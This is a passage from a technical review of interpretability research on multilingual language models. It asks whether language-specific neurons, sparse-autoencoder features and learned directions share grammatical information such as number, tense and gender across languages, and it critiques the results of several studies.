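Perplexity can rise even if the model's grammar is intact. Suppose turning off the French neurons halves the probability of every French word at each token and shifts the other half to English words. French perplexity would double, but the ratio between the probabilities of a French verb's singular and plural forms would not change, so the model would still choose the right form whenever it wrote in French. Comparing that ratio before and after the intervention would show whether agreement had suffered, but Tang and colleagues measured only perplexity and overall quality.

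The paper's one detailed example looks more like a loss of script than of grammar. The researchers asked Llama-2-70B, in Simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Everest. With the Chinese neurons turned off, the model began with the same sentence as before but in Traditional characters, repeated it in English, and then wrote the mountain's name partly in Latin letters. The Chinese sentences remained grammatical, but Chinese has no case endings or verb agreement, so this example could not reveal damage to either.

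Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, examined the influence of script in four Llama and Gemma models. They selected neurons by entropy, then rewrote the text in the Latin alphabet and selected them again. The number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either was typically below 0.3 in the smallest Llama model, so two sets of equal size would share fewer than half their neurons. The sets also overlapped little in larger models that could translate the romanised text fairly well, so a failure to understand that text does not mainly explain the difference.

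When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence instead, the sets changed much less, and the same ratio often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Most of the selected neurons therefore do not depend on word order. But shuffling leaves word endings intact, so a neuron that responded to a plural or case ending could remain in the set. Romanisation tests such a neuron better, because it changes the spelling of the ending but not its grammatical function.

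Some language-specific neurons may still be involved in grammar. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) lists one in layer 31 described as "activation on Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes", mainly in religious or formal text. The paper also suggests that other neurons might help produce a particular part of speech in one language. A description of when a neuron is active is weaker evidence than an intervention. Many Arabic prefixes also correspond to separate words in English, such as *the* and *and*, so this neuron may respond to common strings of letters rather than to a grammatical category.

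## Switching the output language by setting neurons

Tang and colleagues made Llama-2 answer in the language of the question by raising the activations of language-specific neurons. In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) tried the same kind of control without giving the model a question. They fixed 2,000 neurons at values typical of one language, let the model write freely, and counted how often it wrote in that language. In one of the smaller models, the average rate rose from 9% to 88%.

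They studied eight generative models from the XGLM, BLOOM and Llama-2 families in six languages: English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. "Neuron" has a broader meaning here than in the work on activation entropy. They count 221,184 neurons in the smallest XGLM model, or 9,216 per layer, which matches the total number of outputs from a layer's weight matrices. The count therefore includes units in the attention mechanism as well as feed-forward neurons.

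### Scoring a neuron as a language detector

To find neurons for French, Kojima and colleagues ran 500 texts in each language through the model, 3,000 in total, and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. For each neuron, they then sorted the texts by this average. If the neuron detects French perfectly, the 500 French texts come first.

They used average precision to measure how close a neuron comes to putting all the French texts first in the sorted list. For each French text, they calculated the share of texts up to and including that one that are French, then averaged these shares. For example, if two of five texts are French and they are in positions 1 and 3, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, and the score is 0.83. Since 500 of the 3,000 texts are French, a neuron unrelated to French would score about 0.17.

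A neuron whose value is always lowest on French detects French just as well, but its score is close to the minimum. If all 500 French texts come last, the average precision is

$$\frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500}\frac{i}{2500+i} \approx 1 - 5\ln 1.2 \approx 0.09.$$

For this reason, Kojima and colleagues kept the 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons as well as the 1,000 highest. The entropy rule tends to miss the low-scoring neurons because it counts every value of zero or less as inactive.

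### Few shared neurons, partly by design

In the smallest XGLM model, no two languages shared more than 93 of their 2,000 neurons, which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of less than 5% overlap. Two random sets of that size would share about 18. The figure doesn't hold for the smallest BLOOM model, where Spanish and French shared 168 neurons, or 8.4%, about nine times as many as expected by chance. In Llama-2-7B they shared only 34, but random sets would share about three.

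The scoring method also keeps the overlap low. A neuron that responded equally to Spanish and French, and to nothing else, would score only about 0.5 for each, because half the texts at the top of its list would be in the other language. It would rank below any neuron that detects only Spanish. The entropy rule allows more overlap because it can assign one neuron to several languages.

Kojima and colleagues found most of the selected neurons in the first and last few layers. Llama-2-7B fits this pattern less well, since they estimated that its highest-scoring French and Spanish neurons are mainly towards the final layers.

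### Success rates by model and language

Kojima and colleagues set each selected neuron's output to its median value on texts in the target language while the model generated text. Each model generated 100 texts from a start marker alone, and an automatic classifier identified their language. The table gives the percentage in the target language.

| Model | Average before | English | German | French | Spanish | Chinese | Japanese | Average after |
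|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9 | 89 | 95 | 90 | 78 | 79 | 99 | 88 |
| XGLM-1.7B | 9 | 32 | 91 | 70 | 69 | 65 | 87 | 69 |
| XGLM-2.9B | 9 | 42 | 88 | 61 | 73 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| BLOOM-560M | 12 | 85 | 72 | 93 | 97 | 90 | 74 | 85 |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12 | 88 | 86 | 98 | 97 | 90 | 97 | 93 |
| BLOOM-3B | 12 | 96 | 55 | 93 | 95 | 90 | 87 | 86 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15 | 89 | 23 | 7 | 35 | 50 | 10 | 36 |
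| Llama-2-13B | 12 | 94 | 16 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 22 |

The low rates for Llama-2 may partly reflect its size. A set of 2,000 neurons makes up 0.9% of the smallest XGLM model but only 0.09% of Llama-2-13B. Size can't be the whole reason, since 2,000 neurons are only 0.3% of BLOOM-3B, which switched 86% of the time. Llama-2 also has a much stronger tendency to write in English.

For some languages, only the neurons at one end of the ranking had much effect. Fixing the top 1,000 Chinese neurons in BLOOM-1.7B produced Chinese 1% of the time, while fixing the bottom 1,000 produced it 89% of the time. For French in XGLM-564M, nearly all of the effect came from the top neurons.

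The text can be ungrammatical even when the success rate is high. BLOOM-1.7B had an 86% success rate for German, although its official training data does not include German, and the published samples contain invented words such as *Bundesverwehr*. One of XGLM's Spanish samples is just a list of South American countries. One of its German samples contains *die vorherrschendem schlankheit* ("the prevailing slimness"), where the adjective has the wrong ending for its noun. Kojima and colleagues also found that fixing the values of more than about 10,000 neurons made the text worse and eventually incoherent.

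### Translating into an unnamed language

In a second experiment, Kojima and colleagues asked the models to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, and held the neurons for the language they wanted at fixed values. This tests the quality of the translation as well as the choice of language. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how many short word sequences a translation shares with a correct reference translation. The table gives their results on 100 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professionally translated texts.

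| Target | BLOOM-1.7B, in target language | BLOOM-1.7B, BLEU | Llama-2-7B, in target language | Llama-2-7B, BLEU | Llama-2-13B, in target language | Llama-2-13B, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% → 56% | 1.3 → 1.3 | 0% → 66% | 2.6 → 17.7 | 0% → 22% | 1.5 → 8.8 |
| Spanish | 0% → 2% | 1.2 → 1.2 | 4% → 77% | 3.3 → 16.6 | 2% → 14% | 1.8 → 4.3 |
| French | 0% → 16% | 1.7 → 2.8 | 1% → 58% | 4.1 → 21.5 | 0% → 23% | 1.6 → 10.5 |
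| Chinese | 0% → 21% | 0.3 → 0.2 | 1% → 76% | 1.0 → 11.5 | 20% → 93% | 4.4 → 19.1 |
| Japanese | 0% → 6% | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0% → 58% | 0.3 → 10.4 | 7% → 54% | 2.4 → 11.0 |

The models rank in the opposite order on translation. BLOOM, which switched languages readily when writing freely, often repeated the English sentence or wrote something unrelated. XGLM-564M had a BLEU score of zero in every language, and it tended to write the word "Deutsch" when its German neurons were fixed. The Llama-2 models usually produced a translation.

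Fixing the neurons can also make translations worse. When the prompt named German as the target, Llama-2-7B wrote German 96% of the time without any intervention, with a BLEU score of 32.8. Fixing the German neurons as well lowered the score to 24.4. For Japanese, the score fell from 24.3 to 19.7. The model was already writing in the right language, so the intervention must have damaged the translations themselves.

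An explicit instruction could also override the neurons. When the prompt asked for German, fixing the Spanish neurons produced Spanish only 1% of the time. In the one clear exception, the prompt asked for Japanese, and fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time.

### Adding instead of replacing

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, extended this work to 21 languages and to newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya Expanse, a family designed for multilingual use. They used the entropy rule, so their neurons are feed-forward neurons. To switch from one language to another, they added to each target-language neuron its average value in that language, $b_i$, and multiplied the source-language neurons by zero:

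$$a_i \leftarrow a_i + b_i \;\;\text{(target)}, \qquad a_i \leftarrow 0 \times a_i \;\;\text{(source)}.$$

Adding the target-language average to a neuron's value keeps the differences between tokens that replacing the value with the average would erase. For example, if the average is 0.5 and the neuron's values on two tokens are 0.1 and 0.9, replacement gives 0.5 for both, while addition gives 0.6 and 1.4.

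For the main test, Gurgurov and colleagues asked six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in each language and tried to force an answer in another language. The table shows how often Llama-3.1 answered in the intended language when they selected neurons from the 5% with the lowest entropy. DiffMean, an established steering method, adds the difference between the average activations for the target language and those for the other 20 languages.

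| Method | Target neurons only | Source neurons turned off as well |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Replacement | 32.8% | 42.8% |

Even the best method therefore failed almost half the time. It worked better for languages with plenty of training text, such as Chinese, Japanese and German.

When Gurgurov and colleagues turned off Llama-3.1's English neurons without choosing a replacement language, the model answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. When they turned off its French neurons too, the answers that changed language were mostly in Russian. Setting the neurons to zero was not enough, so they had to use −1 in Llama-3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo.

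### Related languages and deeper layers

Unlike Kojima and colleagues, Gurgurov and colleagues found that some languages share most of their language neurons. In Llama-3.1, Swedish and Danish shared 290, about two thirds of each language's set according to the published counts, and Dutch and Afrikaans shared 250. Even if both sets were drawn at random from the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, Swedish and Danish would share only about 39. The two studies differ partly because the entropy rule allows a neuron to belong to several languages, and partly because the earlier study included no pair of languages as close as Swedish and Danish.

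Tibetan had 1,492 neurons, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, while French had 269 and English 61. Languages with non-Latin scripts shared few neurons with those in the Latin alphabet. Verma and colleagues similarly found that rewriting a text in another script changes most of the selected neurons. This suggests that Swedish and Danish may share so many neurons partly because they are written similarly.

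In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) selected neurons differently. They defined a neuron as one row or column of a weight matrix, in either the attention or the feed-forward part. They measured how much a layer's output changed when they removed each neuron, and kept the neurons that mattered for every document in a language. In Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B (a version of Llama-2 adapted for conversation), the resulting sets also overlapped more between languages of the same family. The sets overlapped much less in BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM after training to follow instructions.

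This method doesn't test whether a neuron also matters in other languages, so "language-specific" is a weaker claim here than in the other studies. About 0.02% of Mistral's neurons were in every language's set. Removing language-specific neurons, about 0.13% of Mistral's total, still lowered its average score for summarising non-English text from 25.8 to 0.2, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar mixture among neurons that move a token's vector between a language's own region and a region common to all languages. Some are language-specific, and others are partly shared, especially between similar languages.

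In Llama-3.1, Gurgurov and colleagues found language neurons mostly in layers 17 to 28 of 32. In Llama-2, the same entropy rule had also found many near the beginning. They suggest that differences in architecture or training data caused the shift. The models' ages alone do not explain it, because the entropy rule also placed most language neurons near the end in BLOOM, an older model from 2022. Kojima and colleagues found language neurons at both ends of BLOOM, so the locations also depend on the scoring method and on which units one counts.

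### Sharing that varies from one example to the next

A fixed label such as "French neuron" describes a neuron's average behaviour over a large amount of text. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) instead classified feed-forward neurons separately for each example. They gave BLOOMZ-7B the same input in ten languages and checked which neurons had a positive value at the last token, where the model predicts its answer. They called a neuron "all-shared" if it was positive in all ten languages, "partial-shared" if in two to nine, "specific" if in only one, and "non-activated" if in none.

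Non-activated neurons were the largest group overall, but the proportions of the other groups varied by task. Natural language inference and a task on edited facts had far more all-shared neurons than fact recall, which had more partial-shared and specific ones. This may be because factual answers are often names or words that differ between languages, while inference labels can be much the same in all of them. BLOOMZ had more all-shared neurons than BLOOM, which suggests that training a model to follow instructions increases sharing.

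Almost no neuron stayed in the same category across all examples in the fact task. This result doesn't contradict the studies of language-specific neurons as strongly as Wang and colleagues suggest. A neuron active on 60% of French tokens is inactive on the other 40%, so its category would change between examples even if its average behaviour were stable.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that adding languages increases sharing, because the proportion of partial-shared neurons rose with the number of languages. The definition of "partial-shared" would produce this rise on its own. Suppose each neuron has a 20% chance of being active in each language, independently of the others. With three languages, about 10% of neurons would be partial-shared (active in exactly two). With nine languages, 56% would be (active in two to eight).

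As evidence that sharing doesn't follow language similarity, they report that German shared about as many neurons with Chinese as with French in the upper layers. But BLOOMZ is a poor model for judging which languages German resembles, because German is not one of BLOOM's official training languages.

The all-shared neurons, which are active in every language on the same input, mattered most for the output. Disabling them lowered performance on the tasks by up to 91.6%, but the experiment doesn't separate neurons that carry meaning or grammar from those that the models need for any input.

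### Using language neurons to improve a model

If language neurons control how well a model handles Hindi, adjusting them might let it apply in Hindi what it has learned in English. Mondal and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo, both trained on English tasks. They set the target language's neurons to zero, to their average value or to other typical values. On natural language inference, using the average changed Llama's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi, from 70.0% to 70.4% in Urdu and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. Mistral Nemo's accuracy in Hindi fell from 76.1% to 69.8%.

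The results on question answering were more erratic. In Llama, setting the neurons chosen by the entropy rule lowered the share of Chinese answers that exactly matched the correct phrase from 56% to 10%, while setting those chosen by another method raised it to 61%. Mondal and colleagues think the model also uses many of these neurons for the task itself, so overwriting them destroys information it needs.

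Gurgurov and colleagues reported better results in *Language Arithmetics*, with gains of up to 10–20% on some tasks and little change on many others. They attribute the difference partly to adding values instead of replacing them. However, their models had not been trained on the tasks, so they had much more room to improve. On natural language inference, Llama-3.1 started at 29% in Hindi and 13% in Urdu, below the 33% expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Activating the neurons of almost any language also improved the Hindi and Urdu scores, which could mean that the intervention mainly helped the model answer in the expected format.

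Another option is to train the neurons. Mondal and colleagues trained only the English neurons, only the target language's neurons, or both on English inference data. Accuracy stayed the same, and training random neurons did just as well. This is not very surprising, since Hindi neurons can learn little Hindi from English examples.

In *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026) instead trained the neurons on text in the target language, using up to 100 million tokens for each of 12 languages, including Maltese, Welsh and Nepali. They updated only 0.2% to 1% of Llama-3.1's parameters. The table gives average scores across the languages. The translation column shows BLEU for translation from English on FLORES-200, and the other columns show accuracy.

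| Training | Translation | Reading comprehension | Topic classification | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 66.5 | 40.9 | 63.1 |
| Language neurons | 16.6 | 66.8 | 44.9 | 63.0 |
| Random neurons | 15.8 | 59.8 | 34.1 | 58.8 |
| Whole model | 9.3 | 21.2 | 11.2 | 25.5 |

Training the language neurons worked best overall, but training random neurons produced most of the gain in translation. The main advantage of the language neurons was that training them did less damage to the model's other abilities. Gurgurov and colleagues also found that this training made the model's vectors for a sentence and its translations more alike, even though the neurons were chosen for being specific to particular languages.

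Zhao and colleagues had earlier improved Mistral-7B with just 400 documents per language. Its average score across four tasks rose from 15.1 to 16.9 in Swahili and from 25.6 to 28.5 in Thai. But its English score also rose, from 41.1 to 44.6, even though the training text contained no English. Either the selected neurons were not specific to those languages, or the training taught the model something more general about the tasks.

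### Do meaning, number and tense survive the switch?

Switching the output from English to French changes its vocabulary, spelling, word order and agreement all at once. A successful switch therefore cannot show whether the neurons control French grammar directly or only make French words more likely, with the rest of the model then supplying the matching grammar.

A more informative test would check whether the meaning survives the switch. Kojima and colleagues' translation experiment partly does this, since Llama-2's BLEU scores could not have risen so much if the output had lost the meaning of the English. Gurgurov and colleagues' published examples also make sense. When asked in Russian where it was from, Llama-3.1 replied in German that it came from Germany, using the correct verb form for "I". However, Gurgurov and colleagues measured only the language of the answers, and they acknowledge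 that the quality of forced output needs more study. They also cite Chou and colleagues (2025), who switched the language by changing one feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into separate patterns) and found that the meaning largely survived.

None of these measures isolates grammar. BLEU penalises a wrong plural about as much as a harmless synonym. In one of Kojima and colleagues' examples, the English sentence mentions three main structures at Machu Picchu, including "the Room of the Three Windows". With its French neurons fixed, Llama-2-7B correctly wrote *trois structures principales* and *la Salle des Trois Fenêtres*. With its German neurons fixed, it wrote *die Zimmer mit drei Fenstern*, which either means "the rooms with three windows" or has an article of the wrong gender. The Chinese version kept the number three but replaced Machu Picchu with a different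 place name. Llama-2-7B might have made the same mistakes without the intervention.

The correct French plurals are evidence that the neurons that switch the language are not necessarily the ones that carry number. Kojima and colleagues fixed each selected neuron at the same value on every token, so while the model wrote, those neurons could not distinguish plural nouns from singular ones. Other units must have carried that information. This argument doesn't apply to *Language Arithmetics*, where the neurons' values still varied between tokens.

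It also doesn't show that the other units are shared between English and French. They could include neurons for French plurals that are active on too few tokens to rank as good detectors of French. The model could also have inferred the plural in this sentence from the word *trois* instead of carrying it over from English.

Sentences without such clues would make a better test. One could ask a model to translate "The doctor slept" and "The doctors sleep" into an unnamed language, set its French neurons to fixed values, and check the number and tense of the French verb. Translations from a prompt that names French would show how many errors the model makes without this change. If setting the neurons caused no extra errors, number and tense would not depend on variation in those neurons. To find out whether English and French use the same neurons for these properties, one would then have to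 change neurons found in English, such as those for number, while the model was writing French.

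## Shared directions instead of shared neurons

Almost all the counts of grammar neurons so far treat each coordinate of a model's activations separately. If a model encodes grammatical number as a direction across many hidden dimensions, two languages could share that direction even though their top-k sets differ, or the reverse. Researchers have therefore compared the directions, and some experiments have used a direction found in one language to change how the model handles grammar in another.

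### How counting neurons can mislead

Suppose a layer has two neurons. In Spanish, their activations average (1, 1) for plural words and (−1, −1) for singular words, so the direction for grammatical number is (1, 1). Both neurons are equally informative, and which one ranks first depends on noise in the data. If Finnish uses the same direction, neuron 1 may still rank first in Spanish and neuron 2 in Finnish. The two top-1 sets then have no overlap, even though the languages encode number in the same way.

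Now suppose that Finnish plurals average (1, −1) instead, and Finnish singulars (−1, 1). Both neurons still separate singular from plural in both languages, so in a larger layer both would enter both top-k sets and count as shared. But the two directions are at right angles, because

$$(1, 1)\cdot(1, -1) = 1 - 1 = 0.$$

A probe trained on Spanish would add the two values. For Finnish, the sum is zero for both singular and plural words, so the probe can't tell them apart.

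Both errors come from the choice of axes. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the activations stay the same, but one axis now runs along (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). In the first case, both languages then encode number on the same axis, so the overlap is complete. In the second, each language encodes number on a different axis, so the overlap is zero.

Cosine similarity does not depend on the choice of axes. It is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for two that point in opposite directions. In a layer with 768 hidden dimensions, two random directions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(768\pi)}$, or 0.03.

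A low overlap can go with a fairly high cosine. Suppose the coordinates of two directions are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, which makes their cosine about 0.5 too. About 10 of the 50 largest coordinates out of 768 in each direction would then coincide, which matches the 20% average overlap in the 43-language study. This is only a rough guide, because the study chose neurons by greedy search rather than by coordinate size. But a 20% overlap is compatible with two directions that are much more alike than random ones, though far from identical.

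### Gender directions in m-BERT

Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, compared directions in m-BERT using short online biographies, about 256,000 in English, 43,000 in French and 47,000 in Spanish. Each biography had a label for the person's perceived gender, based on names and pronouns. Perceived gender differs from the grammatical gender of a word like *table*, but French and Spanish adjectives that describe a person usually agree with the person's gender.

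They averaged the last-layer vectors of all the tokens in each biography and trained a linear classifier on these averages to predict gender. They then tested it on the other two languages without further training.

In a second experiment, they tried to remove gender from the vectors. They trained a classifier, took the direction $w$ (with length 1) that it used, and subtracted the part of every vector that lay along it:

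$$h \leftarrow h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

They trained a new classifier on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this 100 times. If two languages encode gender in the same directions, removing the French ones should also make gender unpredictable in English. The table gives the accuracy of gender prediction.

| Language tested | Always guessing the more common gender | Classifier from the same language | Classifiers from the other two | Own directions removed | Another language's directions removed |
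|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.7% | 99.3% | 97.3–98.1% | 53.7% | 97.6–98.1% |
| French | 71.5% | 97.5% | 94.6–96.0% | 71.4% | 94.9–95.1% |
| Spanish | 72.6% | 86.0% | 84.0–84.1% | 72.5% | 82.6–82.8% |

The classifiers transferred almost perfectly, but the removal hardly transferred. Gonen and colleagues explain this by comparing the 100 directions from each language. The first English and French directions had a cosine of 0.777, the second pair 0.597, and the third 0.453. The average over all pairs was 0.037, close to the 0.03 expected for random directions. So the languages share a few directions, which are also the best predictors, and each has many weaker ones of its own.

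A classifier can work in another language with only one good shared direction, but erasing gender requires removing every direction that carries it. Even the first English and French directions match only partly. Projecting the French direction out of the English one leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.777^2}$, or 63%, of its length, which a new classifier can use to predict gender.

As a control, Gonen and colleagues kept only the English gender directions and then removed either the French gender directions or the same number of random ones. Removing the French directions eliminated more of the variation than removing random ones, so the partial match isn't just a result of how many directions were removed. But the experiment covers only three related languages and only the last layer of m-BERT, which may be more language-specific than the middle layers.

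### What a sparse autoencoder does

Gonen and colleagues needed labels to find their directions, but researchers can also look for meaningful directions without labels by training a sparse autoencoder. This small, separate network breaks a model's activation vector into a few parts, each with its own direction, and then rebuilds the vector from them.

Researchers look for shared directions instead of shared neurons because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) cites a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A model may represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, in which case every neuron contributes to many concepts.

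To see how the parts can separate again, suppose a two-neuron layer encodes "plural" along (0.71, 0.71) and "past" along (0.71, −0.71). The Russian verb *spali* ("they slept") is both. If the layer represents plural with a strength of 2 and past with a strength of 1, the vector is

$$2\,(0.71,\ 0.71) + 1\,(0.71,\ -0.71) = (2.13,\ 0.71).$$

Neither neuron's value alone tells us whether the verb is plural or past, but the two strengths do.

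A sparse autoencoder has to learn both the directions and a rule for calculating the strengths. In its basic form, it computes

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(W_e(x - b) + b_e\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,f(x) + b$$

where $x$ is the model's vector, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is one direction, which researchers call a feature, and the matching entry of $f(x)$ is its strength. Training minimises

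$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that adds up the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. There are more features than dimensions, so many combinations of features could produce the same vector. The penalty favours those with few active features, in the hope that each feature then stands for a single concept.

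The penalty also makes the estimated strengths too small, because smaller estimates lower the loss. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore used a gated version, which first determines whether a feature is active and then separately estimates its strength.

### Finding grammar features in Llama-3 and Aya

Brinkmann and colleagues studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, which each have eight billion parameters. More than 90% of Llama-3-8B's training text was English, while Cohere designed Aya-23-8B for 23 languages. For each model, they trained one autoencoder on the output of layer 16, the middle layer, using 250 million tokens of The Pile, a mostly English text collection. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, eight for each of the model's 4,096 hidden dimensions.

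To check that the autoencoder worked outside English, they replaced the layer's output in Llama-3 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. A score of 1 means the model predicted as well as before, and 0 means it predicted as badly as with the layer's output set to zero. The score was 0.93 for English and French, 0.85 for Turkish and 0.81 for Chinese.

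They then looked for the features that encode each grammatical value, such as plural or past, in each of the 23 languages:

1. They took sentences from Universal Dependencies, added up the layer-16 vectors of all the tokens, and trained a logistic regression probe to detect the value. They used only attributes annotated in at least six languages.
2. They estimated how much each feature influenced the probe's output. The estimate multiplies the change in a feature between two inputs by the slope of the probe's output with respect to that feature, which they added up over ten points between the inputs.
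3. They kept the 32 most influential features for each probe and compared them across languages.

The overlap reached 50% for some values. Brinkmann and colleagues divided the number of features in both sets by the number in either, so a 50% overlap between two sets of 32 means about 21 shared features. Random sets of 32 would share about 0.03 features on average. Feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. Overlap was higher for attributes that more languages mark, such as number. It was about the same in both models, with a few exceptions such as negation, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training text to develop shared grammar features.

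Random sets are again an easy baseline to beat. Brinkmann and colleagues also compared different grammatical values, and found that the features shared across languages for one value overlapped by 13.9% on average with those for another. For singular and masculine, the overlap was 40.6%. They point out that many words mark both at once, such as French *il* ("he"). The overlap may also arise because each probe was given the sum of a whole sentence, so it could use anything that tends to occur in sentences with masculine or singular words. Either way, a feature shared by many languages need not be specific to one grammatical value.

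### Removing the shared features

Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was in the top 32 for at least two languages, so a feature shared only by Spanish and Portuguese would count. They therefore also ranked the multilingual features by how many languages they influenced and how strongly, and called the top quarter "massively multilingual".

Brinkmann and colleagues set groups of features to zero and tested the probes again. In Llama-3, removing all the multilingual features lowered average performance to 61%, and removing only the top quarter lowered it to 64%, so the probes rely mostly on a small number of widely shared features. Using monolingual features (those in the top 32 for a single language) as the comparison group, they conclude that the probes depend on multilingual features instead.

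That comparison would be stronger if both groups contained equally many features for every language. If a probe's top 32 included 24 multilingual and 8 monolingual features, the first test would remove three times as many of them, and the probe's performance would drop more even if the two kinds were equally important. The selection of massively multilingual features also depended partly on the strength of their effect, which makes a large drop more likely.

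As in de Varda and Marelli's removal experiment, the drop shows what the probes rely on but not what the model uses to predict words.

### Changing grammar in translation

Brinkmann and colleagues tested how multilingual features affect the model's own output by having Llama-3 translate between English, French, German and Turkish. The prompt contained two example translations and then a new sentence. As the model wrote the translation, they raised one multilingual feature, such as the one for past tense, to a multiple of the highest value it had reached on 20 million tokens, changing it only at the latest token of each step. They left the part of the vector that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct unchanged, so any change in the output came from the feature and not from reconstruction errors.

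They tested 64 examples for each combination of languages and attribute. To score a translation, they gave the finished text back to the model without any intervention and checked whether the probe's label had changed, for example from present to past. Raising one feature was often enough to change the tense, number or gender, but for some attributes it often failed. The labels for the other attributes usually stayed the same. This makes it unlikely that the intervention just produced garbled text, since that would probably have changed several labels.

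The published examples suggest that the features act on more than one word. In a translation from English to German, raising the feminine feature changed "he" to *sie* ("she"), but the translation also made Singapore's prime minister and deputy prime minister, both men, into women. In a translation from Turkish, the past-tense feature changed "is showing" to "showed", and a plant's chimney also became a reactor.

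The intervention also took a lot of manual work. Brinkmann and colleagues picked each feature by inspecting where it was active, and tried several strengths to find the best one. These strengths were usually above anything the model produces by itself, a problem that Antverg and Belinkov's large shifts also had. According to Brinkmann and colleagues' project page, pushing a feature too far sometimes made the model write nonsense. Some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the translations.

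The result is still more direct evidence than any count of overlapping hidden dimensions, because the same feature changed the grammar of the output in several languages.

### How much depends on the autoencoder

A different autoencoder could have given different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one feed-forward block in Llama-3-8B, only 30% of the features appeared under different starting weights. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on feature strengths were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

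Grammar features may be among the more stable ones, meaning those that reappear when an autoencoder is trained again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared about 75% of the time, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Automatic descriptions mentioned phrases, syntactic roles and constructions more often for stable features, and word fragments, capital letters and punctuation more often for unstable ones. Removing stable features also harmed the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

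Gerasimov and colleagues found that even the unstable features lie in a region of the activation space that stays much the same from run to run. The autoencoders just use different axes within it. As in the two-neuron example, the number of shared features therefore depends on which axes the method happens to use.

Brinkmann and colleagues described all 23 languages with the same autoencoder, so different starting weights are less of a problem for comparing languages than for comparing models. The number of features in the autoencoder matters more. A small autoencoder may have one feature for plural nouns in every language, while a larger one could split it into a Romance feature and a Slavic one, which would lower the measured sharing even though the language model had not changed.

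The autoencoder's training text could also bias the result. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained only on English represent rare language-specific features weakly or not at all and capture relations between languages poorly. It recommends training on many languages to preserve both. If Brinkmann and colleagues' autoencoder had no features for, say, the Turkish plural, that information would have ended up in the reconstruction error, which interventions on features cannot reach (*Language Defaults Before Content*, 2026). The lower reconstruction scores for Turkish and Chinese are consistent with some loss of this kind, which would make the languages look more alike than they are. Poor coverage of relations between languages would have the opposite effect, so the overall bias could go either way.

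### Moving one direction between languages

Boguraev and colleagues avoided these choices by learning a direction from its effect on the model's output. They studied 15 languages and four generative models (mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama-3.2) with one to about three billion parameters.

The method, distributed alignment search, starts from two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". Let $b$ be the vector at some position in the first sentence and $s$ the vector at the same position in the second. The intervention replaces the part of $b$ that lies along a direction $a$, of length 1, with the corresponding part of $s$:

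$$b' = b + \bigl((s - b)\cdot a\bigr)\,a$$

If $a$ is (0.71, 0.71), $b$ is (−1, −0.6) and $s$ is (0.8, 1), the result is (0.7, 1.1). Its position along $a$ matches that of the plural sentence, $s$, and its two coordinates still differ by 0.4, as they did in the singular sentence, $b$. This method sets the direction to a value from a real sentence, whereas other interventions raise a feature to several times its maximum.

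Training adjusts $a$ until the model predicts *are* instead of *is*. Boguraev and colleagues learned a separate direction for each language, layer and position in the sentence. They applied directions learned in one language to another without further training, such as the English direction to Russian sentences, and scored each by how much it raised the probability of the intended word relative to the original one.

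They did this for three constructions. In number agreement, the direction changes the verb, and in pronoun gender, it changes the pronoun in sentences like "James lied because he". The third construction is the filler–gap dependency, which is why "I know what she saw" doesn't need an object after *saw*, while "I know that she saw" does.

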